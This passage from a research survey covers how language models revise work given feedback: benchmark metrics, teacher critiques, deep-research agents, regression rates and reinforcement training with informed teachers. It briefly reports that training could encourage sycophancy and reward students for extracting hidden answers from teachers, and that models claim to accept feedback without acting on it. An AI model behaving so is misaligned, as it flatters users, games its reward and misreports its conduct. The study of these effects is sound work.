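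The change in ranking can affect which model a developer picks. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries the four coding models on ten problems, picks the best and then uses it with test feedback on new problems. On HumanEval Pro, choosing by Pass@5 led to an average success rate of 70.8%, while choosing by Seq@3 led to 96.8% at about four-fifths of the testing cost. On MBPP Pro, the rates were 90.2% and 98.4%.

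They also argue that Seq@K measures a separate ability. Across 26 pairs of a model and a task set, excluding coding, the rank correlation between Pass@5 and Seq@5 was 0.68. When they compared only the gains from attempts two to five, it was −0.08. But 11 of the 26 pairs gained nothing from independent retries, which leaves little variation to correlate. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so the correlation could be moderate in either direction.

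### Revisions that miss the point or break something else

To find out whether students follow the feedback, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare attempts before and after revision. It listed each requested change and judged whether the new attempt made it, but was not told which model had written the attempt or whether it had passed. Of 842 revisions with valid requests, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of 165 revisions and chose the same category for 80% of them. Agreement was lowest on DKR, and all the labels are models' judgements, so the shares are approximate.

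Revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never succeeded. In one AdvancedIF task, the student plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered. After feedback that it should have declined, it still answered the question through all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

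A revision that addresses all the feedback can still fail if it breaks something that was right before. This happened mostly on DKR and AdvancedIF, where an answer has to meet many requirements. In one DKR task, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast package under 18 requirements. Its five attempts failed four, three, two, one and one of them. The last attempt fixed the only remaining fault, a harmful generalisation about a group, but proposed rewrites for material that it should have escalated. That broke a requirement that the previous two attempts had met.

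*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a similar mixture of gains and losses. When the student changed a file relevant to a criterion below full marks, the mark rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%. These figures exclude criteria that already had full marks, where a revision could only lower the mark or leave it unchanged.

### Holding on to an earlier answer

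A student shows attachment to an answer most plainly by submitting it again. In Yen and colleagues' coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the previous attempt. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never submitted an identical revision. In the data-science projects, the student resubmitted everything unchanged in 35 of 294 rounds, or 12%.

In one of the faulty coding problems, Qwen used the wrong function name in all five attempts. The task was to detect negative balances in several bank accounts, and the tests called a function named any_account_below_zero. Qwen named its function below_zero. The feedback showed the failed call, including the right name, but Qwen's second and third attempts repeated the first. The fourth included an explanation that the names didn't match, but still used the old one. The fifth was identical to the first. Sonnet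 also started with a wrong name, but changed it after one round of feedback and passed.

A model might write the same program again even without seeing its old answer, so repetition doesn't prove that seeing the answer causes the trouble. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) comes closer to testing this by having models revise one another's drafts to meet exact targets, such as a set length. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more often with each of the other models' drafts than with its own. This result is consistent with attachment, but the other drafts may have been easier to fix.

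Models may also stop looking for alternatives when they revise. When DeepSeek-R1 revised its answers without feedback in *RefineBench*, it wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first turn. In one example in the paper, it first tried several approaches to a probability problem. By the third turn, it mostly checked that its existing solution was consistent and concluded that no substantial change was necessary.

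### Feedback from a teacher that knows the rubric

On DKR, Yen and colleagues compared four conditions by how many of the first attempt's unmet criteria the student met in its best later attempt:

| What the student receives | Unmet criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| nothing, with independent attempts | 36.5% |
| its earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% |
| its earlier answers and a critique from a teacher without the rubric | 36.8% |
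| its earlier answers and a critique from a teacher with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique from a teacher that didn't know the rubric helped no more than another attempt. The privileged teacher, which knew the rubric, doubled the number of repairs. Complete success remained harder. Opus 4.7 had the highest Seq@5 on DKR, at 50%, compared with its Pass@5 of 7%.

The rubric can contain requirements that a student is unlikely to guess. In one task, the student acts as a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires a refusal that explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused on its first attempt but cited the netball team as the reason, and it kept rewording that reason through all five attempts. A teacher with the rubric can point out the missing statement. Part of the gain on such tasks therefore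 comes from learning what the grader will check, rather than from getting better at the subject. This may still be useful in practice, because users also have unstated requirements.

*RefineBench* gives a rough estimate of how much a model gains from knowing what to cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro met every criterion on 29.5% of the problems at first and on 31.3% after five turns of revising without feedback. It reached 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist but wasn't told how to revise. With feedback on the items it had failed, it reached 94.7%, so the checklist alone was enough for most of the improvement.

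When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts in the student's prompt with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on DKR, but hardly changed on AdvancedIF or in coding. A summary may leave out the passage that the student needs to preserve, a problem that gets worse as the text gets longer.

### Research Gap Inference

Deep-research agents plan an investigation, search the web and write a long report with citations. Sabharwal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as students inside the same open-source agent program, LangChain's Open Deep Research. They used 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark in which each task has an expert-written rubric. The rubrics contain 1,998 criteria, about 40 per task, and GPT-5.2 judges whether a report meets each criterion in its task's rubric.

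A teacher could turn every unmet criterion into a request, such as "add a discussion of X". Sabharwal and colleagues wanted feedback on how the student had done its research, and they designed Research Gap Inference (RGI) to produce it:

1. The judge grades the report against the rubric.
2. GPT-4.1, the teacher, receives the met and unmet criteria on facts and analysis, with the judge's reasons for each failure. It also sees the results on citations, as clues to what went wrong, but nothing about presentation.
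3. It groups related criteria and looks for patterns. If the report covers a broad topic but misses the specific points within it, the research was probably too shallow. If a whole group of points is missing, the student may have overlooked the topic.
4. It writes advice on two or three themes. Its instructions forbid it to give correct answers or figures, name papers or laws, or repeat the rubric.

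The student receives only the advice, the original question and its previous report. RGI thus uses a privileged teacher but is designed to leave the research to the student.

One task asked for a survey of deepfake detection and its regulation. GPT-4.1's first report scored 50.0 out of 100. The teacher advised it to study specific detection systems, use the primary legal texts, and quantify how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. The revised report cited the relevant article of the EU's AI Act, gave the compliance date, and quantified the decline in performance. It scored 79.0, but it dropped a correct statistic about harm to women.

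Advice is less useful when the student can't find the evidence. For a task on the finances of CME Group, an American exchange operator, the teacher recommended quarterly filings instead of annual summaries. GPT-4.1 found the operating cash flow for early 2024 but not for early 2025, so every calculation that needed both figures failed. It also replaced a correct figure for net income with a wrong one, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

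### One round of feedback

Sabharwal and colleagues measure what a revision gains and loses with two rates:

incorporation rate = criteria newly met / criteria unmet before the revision

regression rate = criteria newly unmet / criteria met before the revision

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the incorporation rate and the regression rate to study requests for specific content. If a report meets 20 of 40 criteria, and a revision meets 8 new ones but loses 3, its incorporation rate is 40% and its regression rate is 15%.

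The table shows the weighted scores out of 100, followed by the incorporation and regression rates in brackets. In the self-reflection condition, the student gets only the sentence "Please reflect on your current report and revise it," with no diagnosis.

| Student | First report | Self-reflection | One round of RGI | Two rounds of RGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 (15%, 13%) | 53.1 (35%, 15%) | 54.5 (27%, 19%) |
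| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 (16%, 15%) | 56.2 (37%, 17%) | 51.2 (27%, 24%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 (26%, 16%) | 65.4 (40%, 13%) | 69.4 (32%, 9%) |

Self-reflection changed which criteria the reports met but had almost no net effect on how many. GPT-4.1 met 158 criteria it had previously missed but no longer met 145 others. DeepSeek gained 199 and lost 198, even though it made 38% more searches and wrote a report that was 42% longer. Without being told what to fix, the models evidently put their extra effort into the wrong places about as often as the right ones.

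One round of RGI raised the scores by 8 to 15 points. The gain over self-reflection, which gives the student the same number of revisions, was 12.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 11.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.7 for DeepSeek. Under both methods, revised reports stopped meeting criteria they had previously met at about the same rate, so RGI's advantage came from meeting more new criteria. The largest gains were in breadth and depth of analysis, where GPT-4.1 improved by 23 points, compared with 11 for factual accuracy.

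The incorporation rate of 35% to 40% is not directly comparable with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose five agents made more than 90% of the requested changes. Chen and colleagues count only the criteria that the feedback asked for, often just one per round, while Sabharwal and colleagues count every unmet criterion, including those on presentation, which RGI excludes.

### Why the gains don't accumulate

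After a second round of RGI, GPT-4.1's score fell by 5 points. Its new report failed 24% of the criteria that its previous report had met. GPT-4.1-mini barely improved, and only DeepSeek kept a clear gain.

The two rates explain how this can happen even when the feedback is still useful. The net change in the number of criteria met is

(incorporation rate × criteria unmet) − (regression rate × criteria met).

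After one round, GPT-4.1's reports met 1,192 criteria and missed 806. In the next revision, the model met 219 of the missed criteria (27.2%) but lost 281 of those it had already met (23.6%). Each additional criterion a report meets leaves fewer to gain and more to lose in later revisions.

Gains and losses cancel out when the share of criteria met equals i / (i + r), where i is the incorporation rate and r is the regression rate. In the second round, this balance point was 54% for GPT-4.1, but its reports already met 60% of criteria, so that share fell. DeepSeek's low regression rate put its balance point at 78%, above the 69% its reports met. If the rates stayed the same, further rounds would only move each student towards its balance point. The formula also fits self-reflection, where DeepSeek's balance point was 62%, almost exactly the share of criteria its first reports met.

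Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to how these agents revise. The program starts a new cycle of planning, searching and writing each time, although the student's prompt includes an instruction to keep whatever remains valid. A fact that the new report omits counts as lost even if the student never decided to remove it. In the second round, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its cited web addresses and 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek kept 54% of its addresses and 27% of its sequences, and lost far fewer criteria.

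Three models are too few to prove the explanation, and DeepSeek differed in other ways. Its final reports averaged about 10,200 words, compared with 2,500 for GPT-4.1, so it had more room to add material without removing any. It also processed about four times as much text as GPT-4.1 in that round.

Sabharwal and colleagues also found that a second round helped mainly on tasks that scored low after the first. For GPT-4.1, the tasks that improved had averaged 44.7, and those that got worse had averaged 66.2. They take this as a sign that a good report has more to lose, which agrees with the formula. But chance would also produce some of this pattern, because a report that scored unusually well by luck tends to score lower next time.

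Chen and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed how the agent revises. With one requested change per round, OpenAI's deep-research agent damaged 29.6% of the criteria that its report had covered at least partly. This fell to 16.1% when GPT-4.1 first turned the request into a step-by-step edit plan, and to 10.7% when a separate model made the revision. The report's coverage of the rubric, which had dropped by 3.7 points, now rose by 5.1. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 22 points in the ordinary revision and by 30 with the separate model.

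The agents also undid earlier corrections. Over several rounds, they continued to carry out about 90% of new requests. But by the fourth version of its report, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far, although the earlier feedback was still in its prompt. Asking for several changes at once worked better than asking for one, because the agents fixed more and damaged less.

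A more radical remedy is to leave most of the report alone. *ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores a report as an outline with evidence attached to each section. After a follow-up request, it researches and rewrites only the affected sections. On 100 such requests it scored 72.6 out of 100, compared with 59.7 for an agent that rewrote the whole report and 56.8 for one that started the research again. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local editing, because the other two methods used a simpler agent throughout, and Yang and colleagues call this part of their evaluation preliminary.

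## Feedback written from the correct answer, and training to use it

Sabharwal and colleagues' teacher had the rubric but gave only general advice. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the teacher could explain everything except the final answer. It saw the correct answer, a worked solution if there was one, and all the student's earlier attempts, so if a student still fails after ten rounds of feedback, it is unlikely to be because the teacher lacked information.

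### Ten rounds with an informed teacher

The five students were three Llama models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. The nine tasks were:

- mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500);
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA);
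- multiple-choice questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, which covers advanced science);
- multiplying five-digit numbers, once in ordinary arithmetic and once by the rules of base 16.

A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" whenever the teacher wrote it out. The teacher could still describe every step that led to it. For multiplication, the filter also removed the partial products, because a student that had them would only need to add them up.

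Jiang and colleagues compared this feedback with simply telling the three Llama students whether their answers were right, over the same number of rounds. On AIME 2024, the informed teacher's feedback added 26.7 points to Maverick's score, 33.3 to Scout's and 26.7 to Llama 3.3's. The test has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to eight, ten and eight problems. On GPQA, the gains were 10.6, 13.1 and 6.6 points. When the student's own model wrote the feedback and had the correct answer, scores were generally between those from the informed teacher's feedback and those from the verdict alone.

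GPQA offers four options per question, so a student that ruled out each rejected option would need at most four attempts. With verdict-only feedback, Maverick had ten attempts and its earlier answers in the prompt, but still left about 14% of the questions unsolved. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often stuck to one or two options even after repeatedly being told these were wrong. This is some of the best evidence of resistance to feedback in the paper, because ruling out an option takes no knowledge of science.

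### A ceiling built from the failures

Accuracy typically rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then flattened. To judge how much higher it could have gone, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the records of problems that Claude never solved and attribute each error to the feedback, the student's failure to use sound feedback, or something else, such as an ambiguous question. Two people labelled samples of the errors, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time.

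On the four tasks with these labels reported, failure to use the feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the unsolved problems. Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. For Claude with extended thinking on GPQA, the split was 85.7% to 14.3%, which would result from seven unsolved problems divided six to one.

The ceiling is the accuracy a student would reach if it made full use of the feedback it got. It apparently counts the problems the student solved plus the failures that o4-mini attributed to the student. If a student solved 80% of the problems and o4-mini attributed three quarters of the failures to the student, the ceiling would be 95%. On AIME, even the best students ended 15 to 25 points below their ceilings, and on GPQA they ended 3 to 8 points below.

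If this is how the ceiling works, a student falls short of it as soon as o4-mini attributes one failure to the student, so the size of the gap matters more than the fact that every model fell short. The label also covers students that tried to follow a correct hint but lacked the skill. For example, a student that can't multiply reliably in base 16 may accept all the feedback and still get the wrong product. No student scored above 20% on base-16 multiplication after ten rounds, while both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication.

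Students do much better when the feedback points to a fault in an existing text. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without the feedback. On answers that researchers had deliberately damaged, a large model fixed the fault in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without, and a small model in 77.9% and 42.7%. On more natural data, the large model fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without, and the small one 53% and 26%. The large model evidently found many of the faults by itself, so feedback helped it less. Even with feedback, it failed to fix about one in nine of the faults in the more natural data.

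### Confidence, familiarity and repeated answers

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the resistance. They measured a student's confidence by its semantic entropy, which is low when the student keeps giving answers with the same meaning. They drew 50 answers from the student, grouped those that agreed, and calculated

H = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

where P(i) is the probability of group i. If one answer has a probability of 90% and another 10%, H is 0.33. If five answers are equally likely, it is 1.61.

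Students later corrected almost none of their initial failures at the lowest entropy, and 40% to 80% of them at higher levels. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as an explanation, but in the final version they conclude that confidence predicts resistance. This relationship partly follows from how they measured confidence, because they drew the 50 answers after the student had read the feedback. A student that gives the same wrong answer nearly 50 times out of 50 will probably give it on the next attempt too. The result shows that resistant students strongly favor one answer, but it doesn't explain why they do.

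Other explanations had less support. Jiang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a subject appeared in Llama 3.3's training data, and found no consistent link between page views and improvement. The number of reasoning steps in a problem made little difference either. The questions that models kept getting wrong also differed from one model to another.

They also asked the students whether they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs. More than 95% of the replies to each question were yes, but the students then failed to make the change. In a similar example from Klissarov and colleagues, a user writes "be concise" after a long explanation, and one leading model replies that it will keep its responses concise but doesn't shorten anything.

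One possible remedy is to keep the students from repeating their answers. Jiang and colleagues first made the students' word choices more random with each round, which helped little because the new answers were mostly new mistakes. They then drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that the student had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the method eliminates wrong options for the student, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that the student made better use of the explanations.

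### Turning a problem into a lesson

Jiang and colleagues thought that training was the most promising remedy but lacked the computing power to try it. Two Google DeepMind papers did try it, one by Klissarov and colleagues and the other, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, by Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026). All five researchers on the second paper also worked on the first, so the two are not independent evidence. Cook and colleagues cite MINT among the evidence that ordinary post-training may weaken a model's use of feedback, which is a reason to train that skill directly.

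Both start from problems with checkable answers and turn each one into a conversation between a student and a teacher. Cupiał and colleagues borrowed this loop for their experiments, but here the teacher also gets private information, such as the correct answer or the results of running the student's code. The reward for a conversation is 1 if the student reaches the right answer and 0 if it runs out of turns.

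Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to write what it wrote in the successful conversations. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from the information it is given. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, a stronger teacher helped noticeably at test time but made little difference during training.

Nothing in this reward mentions feedback. It favours the use of feedback because of how the training compares conversations. Cook and colleagues run eight conversations about each problem and give each one an advantage of

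A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two conversations succeed, each gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the six failures get −0.58 each. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the problem teaches the student nothing. In ordinary single-turn training, this happens with every problem that is far beyond the student. With a teacher's comments, some of the eight may succeed, and they will tend to be the ones in which the student made use of the comments.

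However, a conversation can also be rewarded for success on the first turn, before the teacher has written anything. Cook and colleagues favour early success by discounting rewards by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so success three turns later counts about a third as much (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Training of this kind can therefore improve problem solving, the use of feedback, or both.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes another use of a teacher's private knowledge. When a student mostly fails a training task, a second model reads its attempts and a reference solution and writes a few rules for that task. The student reads these rules before trying again. As in Cook and colleagues' method, the advice helps the student succeed on tasks that are otherwise too hard, so that it can learn from those successes. But here the student is meant to practise the task rather than learn how to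 respond to criticism.

### Leaks, whole and partial

A teacher that sees the answer may reveal it. Klissarov and colleagues instruct the teacher not to, and they checked the conversations of their untrained models for leaks. A program searched each comment for the answer, and a language model judged whether the comment revealed it. Together, the two checks flagged 0.3% of cases, well below the 5% upper limit that Cupiał and colleagues found for smaller teachers. Cook and colleagues give no comparable figure.

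A low leak rate before training doesn't guarantee a low one afterwards. Cook and colleagues point out that the reward encourages the student to extract whatever it can from the teacher. A trained student may be better at this. Hints can also contain part of an answer. In one of the conversations printed by Klissarov and colleagues, the correct answer is 1 + 1/√(x − t). Before reaching it, the trained student mentions a hint to reconsider solutions that tend to 1. A search for the complete formula would miss this hint, even though it reveals the first term.

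The paper prints this conversation beside one with the untrained model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to show that training makes a model more likely to change its answer. The untrained model gives −1/(x − t) three times in a row, but it didn't get the same help as the trained one. The second comment it received recommends a small correction to a solution that tends to 0, and such a correction could never have led to a solution that tends to 1.

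It also had some reason to hold its ground. With z = x − t, the equation in the problem becomes

−U′ + U²U′ = U″ − 1/z²

and if U = −1/z, the largest term on each side is −1/z². The rejected answer therefore satisfies the equation to leading order. The paper prints the problem in shortened form, so a condition that excludes this answer may be missing. Even so, the pair of conversations is weak evidence of stubbornness.

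### Results after training

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems in conversations of up to four turns. They tested it on 500 other problems with up to ten turns. For comparison, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on single answers. One version of this baseline drew 32 answers per problem, the most that eight four-turn conversations can contain.

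The two kinds of training led to similar scores on the first turn. After that, the model trained on conversations scored higher, and its lead kept growing beyond the four turns it had trained on. The advantage carried over from mathematics to programming and vice versa. Supervised training on successful conversations helped less than reinforcement learning.

Another of their tests uses a different kind of feedback. The Lost-in-Conversation benchmark splits a problem into pieces, and a simulated user reveals one per turn. The table shows success rates on its mathematics problems.

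| Training on Omni-MATH | Complete problem | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| supervised, single answers | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| reinforcement learning, single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| supervised, conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| reinforcement learning, conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning are about equally good at complete problems, but the one trained on conversations is 6.2 points better at problems whose information arrives in pieces. Better problem solving can't easily explain that difference. The gap between the two kinds of problem fell from 29.3 points before training to 24.2 after it, so most of the difficulty remains.

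A student that lacks information should ask for it, but this training alone did little to encourage that. Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage of supervised training, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions. The chance of a replacement was 0.75^t on turn t, so it fell from 75% on the first turn to 32% on the fourth. To make the questions useful, they let the model see the solution while it wrote them. After both stages, the student was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on the divided problems and made far fewer premature attempts.

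Klissarov and colleagues applied the same idea to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using private mathematics problems. On HardMath2, a set of difficult problems in applied mathematics, the trained model with a teacher's feedback nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on single answers helped only slightly. They also tested the models with a teacher on three subjects outside mathematics:

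| Task set | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain over the untrained model is 6.9 points, but two thirds of it comes from Linguini. Cupiał and colleagues' teachers also helped most on Linguini once they saw the answers, so the leak check would have been worth repeating there. Even with an informed teacher, the trained model still fails to solve most of the ARC and Codeforces problems.

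### Better use of feedback or fewer repeated mistakes

The comparisons with single-answer training make it unlikely that the gains come from better problem solving alone. The trained models improve more after the first turn, which was the aim of the training. But a model could do this without understanding the feedback any better, by learning not to repeat failed answers.

Some of the gains appear without a teacher. Klissarov and colleagues tested their trained model on ten other tasks in which it acts over several turns and sees only the results. It did better than both comparison models on seven. Its score rose from 75.0% to 87.5% in a maze and from 53% to 72% on a word-grouping puzzle, but fell from 21.3% to 18.7% on a code-editing test. The average gain over the untrained model was nearly 5 points, but the median was 2.7. A student that has learned to try something else after a failure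 would do better both on tasks like these and with a teacher.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model both to predict the teacher's comments and to write the student's answers, without seeing the teacher's private information. At test time, it criticised and revised its own work, and it did better than a model that received comments from an informed teacher. Its own comments contained no outside information, so the gain can't have come from using such information better. The model had become better at finding its own mistakes or at using extra turns to think.

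Testing the trained and untrained models with only a verdict after each failure would show how much of the gain depends on the teacher's words. If the trained model kept almost all of its lead, it would mostly have learned to stop repeating itself, whereas a smaller lead would mean it had learned to use explanations. Neither paper includes this comparison with the trained models, although Jiang and colleagues' verdict-only condition shows that it would be simple to run.

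Training with an informed teacher could also encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The teacher has access to the correct answer throughout, so a student that accepts every comment will usually be rewarded for it. Klissarov and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later work. In MINT, some teachers without that access lowered their student's performance overall, and a student trained to be more receptive might do even worse with such teachers.

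## Whether the measured gains follow the theory

The theory of Xu and colleagues depends on the feedback being correct, just as a student who accepts every comment does well only when the comments are right. Under that condition, the theory makes three predictions that we can compare with the benchmark results: richer feedback should help more, informative feedback should never be worse than a verdict alone, and its advantage over a verdict should grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

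Any such test is rough. The regret guarantee applies to HELiX, which keeps several hypotheses and explores among them. Most students in the benchmarks just read their history and write another answer, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that this greedier approach has no guarantee. They also point out that nobody can estimate the transfer eluder dimension directly for a language model. We can therefore only compare the content of the messages with the four kinds of feedback in the PIN table.

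### Matching messages to the PIN table

The table below numbers those kinds from 1 to 4: a bare verdict, the position of the first mistake, a correction of that mistake, and the full solution. The matches are approximate. For example, a failed test shows which input the program handles wrongly, but not which line is faulty.

| Students and task | Less informative | More informative | Kinds | Difference |
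|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on MINT (Wang and colleagues) | "good" or "bad" | GPT-4's comments | 1 → 2 or 3 | +12.4 points |
| five models on FeedbackEval (Dai and colleagues) | a fixed sentence | advice from a model that sees the correct code | 1 → 3 | +9.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval Pro (Yen and colleagues) | verdict | failed tests | 1 → 2 | +56 points |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash on HumanEval Pro | verdict | failed tests | 1 → 2 | +13 points |
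| GPT-4 on Blocksworld (Stechly and colleagues) | verdict | first error | 1 → 2 | +27 points |
| GPT-4 on graph colouring | verdict | first error | 1 → 2 | −1 point |
| small agents in HomeGrid (Xi and colleagues) | comment on the last action | advice on the next action | 2 → 3 | +0.045 reward |

None of these experiments covers all four kinds of feedback. They leave out the full solution because most benchmark builders tell their teachers not to reveal it, although GPT-4 came close to revealing it with the cubic equation. A teacher's knowledge doesn't determine the kind of feedback it gives, since the full solution helped Cupiał and colleagues' teachers no more than the final answer did on olympiad problems.

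The measured gains mostly follow the predicted order, but this is weak support for the theory, since almost anyone would expect an explanation to help more than a verdict. A less obvious prediction from the PIN table is that most of the gain comes from knowing the position of the first mistake. Stechly and colleagues' results fit this prediction in Blocksworld but not in their other three tasks.

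Marking every error should help even more than marking only the first. With the 15 attempts that Stechly and colleagues allowed, an ideal agent would open about 28% of random four-digit locks if it learned only the position of the first wrong digit, and all of them if it learned the position of every wrong digit. But on each of the three tasks that had both conditions, GPT-4 scored 2 to 4 points lower with all its errors marked than with only the first marked. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the predicted gain. This is partly because marking an error in these tasks doesn't always show what to fix. When two neighbouring points have the same colour, the message doesn't specify which one to change, and a later step in a plan may be wrong only because of an earlier one.

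### Comments that do worse than a verdict

According to Xu and colleagues' Proposition 1, comments that include a reliable verdict are no harder to learn from than the verdict alone. Wang and colleagues describe their written feedback as including everything in the binary feedback, and the GPT-4 comments printed in their paper contain verdicts such as "This is BAD." So the written comments should have worked at least as well as "good" or "bad" alone.

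On MINT's household tasks, the gains did not follow the theory when GPT-4 could see the reference solution while writing its comments. GPT-3.5 completed 32.8% of the 134 tasks with those comments, and 47.8% with feedback of "good" or "bad" from a GPT-4 that had not seen the solution. The difference is 20 tasks, or about 2.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. This is stronger evidence that the comments did harm than the comparison with no comments provides.

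The theory could fail here in three ways: the feedback could be biased, the student could be unable to interpret it, or the student might never consider the true hypothesis. The last two are unlikely. The same student completed 66.4% of the same tasks with written comments from a GPT-4 that hadn't seen the solution, so it could evidently read and act on this sort of comment. The main change was in what the teacher knew, so biased feedback is the best explanation.

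Suppose any route to the goal earns the reward, but the teacher criticises every move that departs from the reference route. The false hypothesis that only the reference route works would then fit the comments better than the true one, so even an ideal agent would come to believe it, and more comments would make it more certain. Xu and colleagues calculate that a systematic error of size Δ in judging hypotheses adds a term of order √Δ per turn to the regret bound. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would add 0.1 per turn, so a small bias could add substantial regret. Confirming this diagnosis for MINT would require counting how many of the moves that GPT-4 criticised were sound.

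Bias probably also explains why some other teachers lowered GPT-3.5's scores on MINT, since GPT-4's comments raised them. GPT-3.5 may have found some teachers harder to follow than others, but bad advice is the simpler explanation.

In ConvCodeWorld, the problem seems to lie with the model receiving the feedback. Qwen1.5-32B did worse with an expert's advice and accurate test results than with the advice alone, although an ideal agent could have ignored the results and done no worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares rich feedback only with plain reward, but Qwen didn't use the feedback as the theory assumes an agent will.

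When a model cannot think of the true hypothesis, feedback tends to be useless rather than harmful. This may explain why, in Yen and colleagues' tests on domain knowledge, critiques from a teacher without the rubric helped no more than fresh attempts. Some of the requirements were too specific for either model to think of.

Self-feedback offers another test of the theory, because an ideal agent would neither gain nor lose from its own comments. Cupiał and colleagues report scores for 51 combinations of a student and a task set. Self-feedback did better than plain retries in 30 of these, worse in 17 and the same in 4, though many of the differences are small. Both GPT-OSS models did worse with their own feedback on the olympiad and language problems but better on Codeforces, where the copy of the model that wrote the feedback also saw test results. Their gains on Codeforces agree with the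 theory, because the feedback there brought in outside information. Their losses elsewhere suggest that they misdiagnosed their own mistakes.

### Acting on feedback and remembering it

Some failures don't fit any of these three explanations. The theory assumes that an agent can find and carry out the best action under a given hypothesis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this may not hold for every language model. If it doesn't, that could explain why students failed at base-16 multiplication even with accurate hints, and why Vicuna kept typing backslashes after replying that it would remove them.

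The theory also assumes that the agent remembers all its feedback, but the students in Cupiał and colleagues' main experiment saw only their latest attempt and the comment on it. In the PIN example, an agent that learns the position of the first wrong digit needs 19 attempts on average. If it remembers only the last digit it tried there, it sometimes repeats older ones, and the average rises to about 33. A short memory doesn't slow an agent that receives corrections, because the agent only has to change one digit of its latest code. Forgetting should therefore hurt most when feedback is vague.

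Cupiał and colleagues found that longer histories helped, although a second turn made little difference and the larger gain came with the third. They didn't vary how specific the comments were, so their results can't show whether vague feedback needs a longer history.

### Why five attempts can't show exponential growth

In the PIN table, going from four digits to eight multiplies the worst-case number of attempts by 10,000 when the feedback says only whether the guess is right, but about doubles it when the feedback gives the position of the first mistake. To see this in an experiment, researchers would have to vary the solution length and count the attempts students need. A success rate within a fixed number of attempts can hide the effect completely.

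An ideal agent with five attempts at a random four-digit PIN succeeds 0.05% of the time if it is told only whether each guess is right, and 0.7% of the time if it is also told the position of the first wrong digit. A benchmark would show a gain of less than one percentage point, so the positions would look useless. With eight digits, both success rates are practically zero, so a five-attempt benchmark would not show that the positions reduce the maximum number of attempts needed from 100 million to 73.

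Real students know something about their tasks, so suppose instead that a student gets each step right 80% of the time. A student given verdicts makes an independent attempt after each failure, while a student given corrections keeps its answer and fixes the first wrong step.

| Steps | Average attempts, verdicts | Average attempts, corrections | Solved within 5, verdicts | Solved within 5, corrections | Feedback gain |
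|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 92.8% | 100% | 7 points |
| 8 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 60.1% | 99.0% | 39 points |
| 16 | 35.5 | 4.2 | 13.3% | 79.8% | 67 points |
| 32 | 1,262 | 7.4 | 0.4% | 20.4% | 20 points |

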